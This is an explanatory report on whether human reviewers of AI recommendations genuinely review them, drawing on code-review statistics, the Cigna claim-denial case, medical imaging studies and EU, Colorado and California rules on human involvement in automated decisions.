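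Some of the extra changes had no human review, however. The share of changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many without comment.

These figures imply that the number of changes with a human comment grew by a factor of about 1.7, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. Each person seems to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, and the company handled the remaining changes with software and silent approvals. Detailed review did not get faster. The slowest tenth of changes with a human comment took at least 63 hours from first draft to completion before the surge, and at least 73 hours in 2026.

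The steady reversal rate is good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse. It is much weaker evidence that hurried reviewers catch as many errors as before, because automated reviewers took over part of the job and the code may have improved. Developers also reverse a change only if someone notices a problem. He and colleagues acknowledge that the reversal rate misses many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain.

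The result suggests that the lender should consider an automated check before it sends staff twice as many files. But lending errors surface much more slowly than faulty code, which may cause trouble within days, if they surface at all. The lender would therefore have to measure error detection directly.

Automating review may not relieve the time pressure on reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, found no evidence that AI review eliminates the difficulty of keeping up with AI-assisted work. Its interviews suggest that some teams adopt AI review because they already have too much to review.

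Prolific contributors may produce much of the unreviewed work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI authorship, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. An organisation should therefore check whether a few people produce most of the cases that get little review.

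### Review time as a measure

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna would cover for it, and doctors signed off on denying the mismatched claims in batches.

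At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. The doctors may have reviewed a few carefully, but they could have spent a full minute on at most 2% of the claims, even if they spent no time on the rest.

Cigna disputes ProPublica's account. It describes the software as a simple sorting tool that does not use AI, and says the reviews happened after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. Cigna members sued in 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to proceed. At that stage a court takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so the ruling did not settle how the doctors had carried out the reviews.

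At 1.2 seconds per review, the doctors' agreement added almost no evidence that the denials were right. The software may still have matched most of the codes correctly, so the short review time doesn't prove that the denials were wrong.

People can review some decisions properly in seconds. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, AI assistance cut the median time to interpret a case from 6 seconds to 3, without a significant change in diagnostic accuracy. A trained reader can recognise a pattern in an image in 3 seconds, but reading a ten-page loan file takes much longer.

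One reader with 17 years of experience spent at least 40 seconds on a quarter of the cases without AI. With AI, the same reader finished three quarters of them in 4 seconds or less. The AI may have resolved the reader's doubts, or the reader may have stopped investigating them. The times alone are not enough to tell which happened.

AI can make reviews faster or slower. *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence*, a research review, cites one study in which AI reduced reporting time from 170 seconds to 66, and another in which AI increased it from about 4.0 minutes to 4.7. The extra time might come from careful checking or from a confusing display.

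A long review time doesn't prove that anyone was reading. Rastogi's participants had to stay on each case for a set time, and 8 of the 47 said they had rarely or never used all of it. An underwriter can likewise leave a loan file open while taking a phone call. If the lender required at least five minutes per file, staff could open a file and do something else until the five minutes had passed.

The lender can still use time to find reviews that were too short. It could ask careful underwriters to review a sample of each type of application and record the shortest time in which they can read the necessary documents. If that is three minutes for a self-employed applicant, an acceptance after 40 seconds was not a full review. The lender should report the share of reviews shorter than this minimum, because an average of 16.8 minutes could mean that half the reviews took 1 minute and half took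 32.6.

### Agreement by time spent, queue length and position in the shift

Agreement will usually be higher among quick reviews, even if no reviewer is careless, because easy cases take less time and the AI is more often right about them. Overrides also take longer, so review time depends partly on the decision itself. The lender should compare quick and slow reviews at the same level of AI confidence, and stop timing each review when the reviewer chooses an answer. It could then send a sample of the quick acceptances to blind second review.

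Queue length is more informative, because it doesn't depend on what the reviewer decides about the next file. If Reviewer A's detection rate on escalated applications fell from 75% on quiet days to 50% on busy ones, while the false-override rate stayed at 5%, agreement would rise only from 78.2% to 84.2%. If half of the month's 1,500 cases arrived on busy days and all three reviewers behaved like A, the lender could probably see the difference in the team's figures, but not reliably in any one person's.

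Busy days may also bring different cases. An advertising campaign could attract many applicants with steady salaries, and agreement would rise because the AI is better at judging them. The lender could separate the two causes by hiding the recommendation on a random sample of cases on both quiet and busy days. If agreement rises on busy days only when staff can see the recommendation, they are probably copying it more.

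Seeded errors would directly measure how many fewer errors reviewers catch on busy days. The lender would need about 55 seeded errors on busy days and 55 on quiet ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share caught from 75% to 50%. At 45 seeded errors a month, that would take about two and a half months.

The effect of a case's position in the shift is harder to interpret if the order of cases isn't random. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) found that the share of favourable rulings in Israeli parole hearings fell from about 65% to nearly zero within each session, and returned to about 65% after a break. Fatigue or hunger could explain the fall, but the order of cases may also have contributed. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually came last in a session.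 Favourable rulings also took longer, so judges may have produced part of the pattern by avoiding long cases just before a break.

The lender's staff could produce a similarly misleading pattern by doing the easy files first. Agreement would then fall during the day even if the quality of their work stayed the same, and this could hide a rise caused by tiredness. If the software assigns files in random order, a rise in agreement towards the end of a shift is much better evidence of fatigue, especially if the rise disappears after a break while the queue is just as long.

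## What the law accepts as real human review

An organisation may have to prove to a regulator or court that its reviewers do more than approve what the AI recommends. What it has to prove depends on the law. Under the EU's AI Act, the test is whether people are able to oversee the system. Under EU data protection law and California's rules, the test is whether a person took a real part in the decision, while under Colorado's 2026 law it is whether the AI's output influenced the decision. None of these laws sets a required override rate, but under some of them agreement or disagreement with the AI can count as evidence.

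### Being able to step in

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The developer must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any case, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware that they may rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Under a separate article, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

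The lender could meet much of this with an override button, a clear manual and a course on automation bias. These make review possible, but they don't show that it happens. People who know about automation bias can still be subject to it. The testers in Anthropic's experiment could refuse any command, but approved 86% of the dangerous ones. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This resembles blind second review only if the second person can't see the first one's answer.

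Most of the Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A lender can find the date that binds it in the current text of the Act.

People can't use a power to override in cases that never reach them, and the EDPS warned in 2025 that a system won't necessarily escalate its doubtful cases by itself. An audit of oversight should therefore also cover what triggers an escalation.

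### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The article doesn't apply if a person makes the decision, so regulators and courts have had to work out how much that person must do. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require the person's involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

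The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is poor. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had little protection, because the agency would not have counted as the decision-maker and the bank could not have explained the score.

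"Almost all cases" is in effect an agreement rate for refusals. The rate would be high whether bank staff copied the score or read every file and found that poor scores were nearly always a good reason to refuse. The Court did not need to decide between these explanations, because it was deciding where the outcome was really determined, not how well anyone had reviewed it. A lender could therefore have staff who review files carefully and still draw strongly on a score.

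In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's deactivation of drivers whom its software had linked to fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was not much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had. An organisation that can't describe its reviewers may therefore fail to convince a court that their review was real, without the court considering how often they disagreed with the software.

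### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated systems that process personal data and "materially influence" an important decision about someone, such as a loan, a job or a tenancy. An output does this if it is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome. The law excludes some tools, including spreadsheets that need manual analysis. It also excludes systems that only summarise or organise information for a person, provided they don't produce a score, recommendation or other inference that influences the decision.

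The line between a summary and an inference may be hard to draw. A summary that recommends nothing can still lead an underwriter to refuse a loan if it leaves out an employer's letter. The state's August draft defined "other inference" to include any opinion or characterisation. A summary that called an applicant's income "unstable" would probably have counted as an inference, while a list of monthly payments would not.

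Whether an output influenced a person is hard to prove from outside, and the rules deal with this through a presumption. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the text that the state's attorney general adopted on November 19, 2026. If a system produces a score, ranking, classification or recommendation about a person, and the organisation reviews it before or during the decision, the rules presume that it materially influenced the decision. The organisation can rebut the presumption with evidence that

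- the person deciding independently analysed substantial information other than the output,
- they had the time reasonably necessary to do so,
- they had the authority to conduct their own review,
- they had enough expertise in the subject, or
- the decision was inconsistent with the output.

One example in the rules describes a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews each candidate and also looks at an AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

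The presumption determines only whether the law covers the decision, not whether the decision was wrong or discriminatory. If the law applies, anyone refused must receive an explanation within 30 days, including the AI's role in the decision. They can also ask for a human review, which the organisation must confirm within 10 days and finish within 45. AI may not assist in that review, which should prevent a second AI recommendation from influencing the new reviewer, but the first could still influence them if it is in the file.

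The law requires human review only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable, so organisations can refuse some requests. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the adopted rules set out when they may do so. The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, so a lender needs evidence about decisions on existing accounts as well as new applications.

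The explanation people receive can mislead them about human review. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* required organisations to describe any human reviewer's role accurately. In one of its model explanations, a student learns that "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision". A school could send that sentence even if the reviewer had spent only two seconds on the application.

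### From the August draft to the November text

In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law initially proposed two versions of the test and asked the public which to adopt. Under the first, an output was exempt only if its effect was trifling or incidental, however much other factors mattered. Under the second, it could be exempt if other information had played a significantly larger role. Suppose an underwriter bases a decision mostly on payslips and bank statements, but a credit score has a small but more than trifling effect. The law would cover the score under the first version but might not under the second. Byte Back (2026), a blog on privacy law, described the second version as easier for companies to satisfy with their existing workflows.

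The department chose the second version for its October draft. The November list keeps the evidence from that version, adds time, and restores the contrary decision from the first version.

| Evidence against influence | August, first version | August, second version | November text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent analysis of other information | Only as "other persuasive evidence" | Listed | Listed |
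| Authority to decide | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| Subject expertise | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| Time reasonably necessary | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
| Decision inconsistent with the output | Listed | Not listed | Listed |

The first version also listed an independent judgement recorded before the output was available. A lender that keeps records of these judgements would also have good evidence of independent analysis under the November text.

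Time is a useful addition because an outsider can check it more easily than the other items. If careful reading takes ten minutes per file, the lender's three reviewers can properly read at most 2,520 files in their 420 hours. If they decided 3,000, some of those reviews must have been too short, even if the records show that the reviewers were well trained. But the test is whether reviewers had enough time, and a reviewer who has ten minutes for a file may spend only one minute on it.

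The trigger for the presumption also seems to have changed. In the August and October drafts, the presumption arose only if the decision was consistent with the AI's output. The wording that Staney quotes from the adopted rule has no such condition, and in the hiring example it is enough that the manager saw the score. If the condition has been dropped, a manager who departs from the AI's output is now presumed to have been influenced by it and has to rebut this.

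These rules are not yet a settled test. As of December 3, 2026, the attorney general had adopted them, but they were not final. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but a court order has put enforcement on hold. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) explains that the AI company xAI sued in April over the law's predecessor. Staney reports that the hold lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. Even then, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and organisations get 60 days to correct a violation.

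### California's narrower test

California's rules on automated decisions also apply from January 1, 2027, but they cover far fewer reviewed decisions. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the technology must "substantially replace" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must understand the output and how to use it, weigh it with any other relevant information, and have the power to decide differently as a result.

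Suppose an underwriter spends ten minutes on a file, understands the AI's score, and agrees that the lender should refuse the loan. California's rules would not cover the decision. In Colorado, the presumption would apply, and the lender would need evidence of what the underwriter did to rebut it. If the lender kept no record of which documents the underwriter opened, it could fail to do so even though the review was good.

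The underwriter who copies 70% of recommendations would be harder to classify. This person has the knowledge and authority that California requires but does the analysis in only 30% of cases, and an ordinary log doesn't show which ones. Authority and expertise are easy to document, but a careless reviewer can have as much of both as a careful one. The analysis is therefore the most important part of the test, and it is also the hardest to prove.

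California narrowed the scope of its rules partly in response to objections. Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* describes complaints that earlier drafts could cover spreadsheets, calculators and tools that merely assist a person. Unlike Colorado, California also exempts many smaller businesses. But for covered decisions, it generally requires the business to let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

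### A contrary decision as evidence

If an AI recommends approving a loan and the underwriter refuses it, the underwriter clearly didn't just copy the recommendation in that case. But the AI can still influence a decision that differs from its recommendation. An underwriter who distrusts the AI may refuse an applicant because the AI recommended approval. Another may see a recommended refusal and offer half the loan, when they would have offered all of it without the AI.

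Contrary decisions are also only a small share of the decisions that the AI did not change. In the earlier example of the copying underwriter, the final decision matched the underwriter's first judgement in 1,139 of 1,500 applications, so the AI didn't change those decisions. But in 984 of them, the underwriter had agreed with the AI from the start. Only the other 155, or 14% of the 1,139, were contrary decisions.

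In lending, this kind of evidence will rarely be available when someone complains. Colorado requires an explanation and an offer of human review when the decision is bad for the applicant.

| AI recommends | Underwriter decides | Bad outcome for the applicant | Contrary decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse | Yes | No |
| Approve | Refuse | Yes | Yes |
| Refuse | Approve | No | Yes |
| Approve | Approve | No | No |

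The applicant most likely to object to the AI is in the first row, where staff agreed with the AI's refusal and the lender has no contrary decision to point to. A contrary decision helps the lender answer a refused applicant only in the second row, where staff were harsher than the AI. When staff overturn a wrong refusal by the AI, human review is working as intended, but the applicant has no refusal to challenge.

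If the lender shows that its staff override 10% of recommendations, that doesn't prove they thought about this one. Staff who override some recommendations can still copy others, and an override rate can't distinguish good review from random changes. The hiring manager in Colorado's example would need evidence about the candidate in question, and a lender should expect to need the same kind of evidence about its own decision.

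Hiring raises a further problem because one decision can affect many people. Suppose an AI ranks ten candidates for one job and the manager hires the second. The manager went against the ranking only in rejecting the top candidate, since the ranking already implied rejecting the candidates ranked third to tenth. The decision is therefore evidence of human review for only one of the nine rejected candidates. If the attorney general accepted it as evidence for all nine, an employer could produce that evidence by routinely hiring the second-ranked candidate without reading any applications.

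An employer loses little by making a sham override of this kind if the top candidates are similar. A lender loses more by refusing a good applicant. In the earlier example it loses $200 in interest, probably more than an explanation and a second review would cost. A lender is therefore unlikely to make sham overrides one case at a time to escape the law.

Using override rates to judge a whole workflow would create the stronger incentive. Suppose staff override 3% of the 1,500 escalated applications, and a manager who worries that this looks like rubber-stamping sets a target of 10%. Staff meet it by overriding another 105 recommendations at random. Because the AI is right on 76% of these applications, the extra overrides would reverse about 80 correct recommendations and fix about 25 wrong ones. The lender would make about 55 more errors, while the higher override rate would make its review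 look more independent.

US bank regulators have long read overrides differently, treating a high rate as a possible sign that the model needs revision. Their 2011 guidance on model risk, meaning the risk of losses from faulty or misused models, also told banks to record why staff overrode a model and to track how those decisions turned out. An override could therefore be evidence of a good reviewer, a bad model or both, but only if someone checks whether it was correct. Colorado's list does not ask for that check, as the bank guidance did.

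### Objections from business and consumer groups

Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that the October version of the presumption confuses correlation with causation. The rule would presume that the AI had influenced a trained reviewer who reached the same answer on independent grounds, and so would penalise agreement between an accurate AI and a competent reviewer.

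The lender's figures partly support this. Even the underwriter who copies 70% of recommendations switched to the AI's answer in only 361 of 1,345 acceptances (27%), so a presumption of influence would have been wrong about the other 73%. But an ordinary log wouldn't show which acceptances involved a switch. Only the lender can keep first judgements or other records of its staff's analysis, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the lender.

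Crenshaw wanted the department to drop the condition that the decision match the output, and to test instead for the reviewer's authority, understanding and independent analysis. If the November text dropped the condition but kept the presumption, the presumption now applies whether or not the decision matches the output. It would then cover more decisions than before, which the Chamber would probably not see as a concession.

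Crenshaw also argues that the presumption removes the incentive to have people review decisions, since a reviewed decision may be covered anyway. This seems right about review that leaves no evidence. But the presumption should increase the incentive for review that an organisation can document, because the organisation has little else to rebut the presumption with. The cost of keeping records could still lead some organisations to stop reviewing and accept that the law covers them.

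Businesses also objected to the law's reach and timing. CCIA (2026), a trade group for technology companies, called Colorado's threshold significantly lower than California's. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups at the October hearing also complained of conflicts with existing laws and too little time to comply. The department had answered earlier requests for more time in the letter accompanying its October draft, saying it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapted. Crenshaw objects that such a statement doesn't bind the attorney general later, and asks for at least twelve months after the final rules are published.

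By contrast, the privacy group EPIC joined two other consumer advocates, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, in urging stronger rules. An EPIC lawyer also testified at the hearing. The department's choice of the second August version had already made the test easier for companies to meet.

The department gave mainly legal reasons for its approach. Many people had asked it to clarify what "materially influence" meant, and the law expressly allows it to use presumptions and examples. It based both August versions on the law's wording, how Colorado law interprets "de minimis" (too small to matter), and the comments it had received. These reasons explain why the department could adopt a presumption, but they don't show that its list of evidence identifies reviewers who catch errors.

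### Whether oversight rules can do harm

Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argues that such rules can make matters worse. Some of the policies prohibited decisions made by software alone, some required that a person be free to override the software, and some required the person's involvement to be meaningful, for instance by demanding explanations of the software's output. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, because they struggle to judge an algorithm's output and explanations don't reliably help. As a result, Green argues, the policies give false reassurance. An agency can adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm and answer its critics by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, that person may take the blame for a system they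 had little power to correct.

VioGén is an example of the second step. Police officers kept its risk score about 95% of the time, and the 2025 protocol allows them only to raise it, although officials could describe them as free to change it. Officers' formal authority to change a score is little evidence that the scores are good enough to decide how much protection a woman receives.

The first step is less secure, because review works in some settings. Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County were more likely to reject a mandatory label when it was wrong, and doctors and an AI together outperformed either alone on the ultrasound scans. A defender of oversight rules could reply that the rules fail when organisations give reviewers too little time or information, and that better rules would fix this. A weaker version of Green's point still holds, because if review works only under some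 conditions, a law that requires a reviewer but no check on those conditions will still give approval to systems where review fails.

Another reply is that reviewers serve purposes besides catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price list other roles, such as giving reasons for a decision, treating the person affected with dignity and taking responsibility. A benefits claimant may reasonably want to explain their situation to a person even if that person catches few of the software's mistakes. But this is an argument for having someone to talk to, and an agency that relies on it shouldn't also present the reviewer as protection against errors.

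Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. Colorado also requires organisations to produce evidence, but only about individual decisions, after they have made them. A lender could rebut the presumption for hundreds of loans without measuring its staff's detection rate.

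Evidence gathered in advance can become outdated when conditions change. If the lender tested its three reviewers on 1,500 cases a month and then doubled the caseload, the result would no longer describe their work. An approval would need to specify the workload, software version and kinds of case it covered, and the organisation would have to repeat the test when any of them changed. Green's proposal also concerns public agencies, which answer to voters. For a private lender, a regulator would have to take the public's place.
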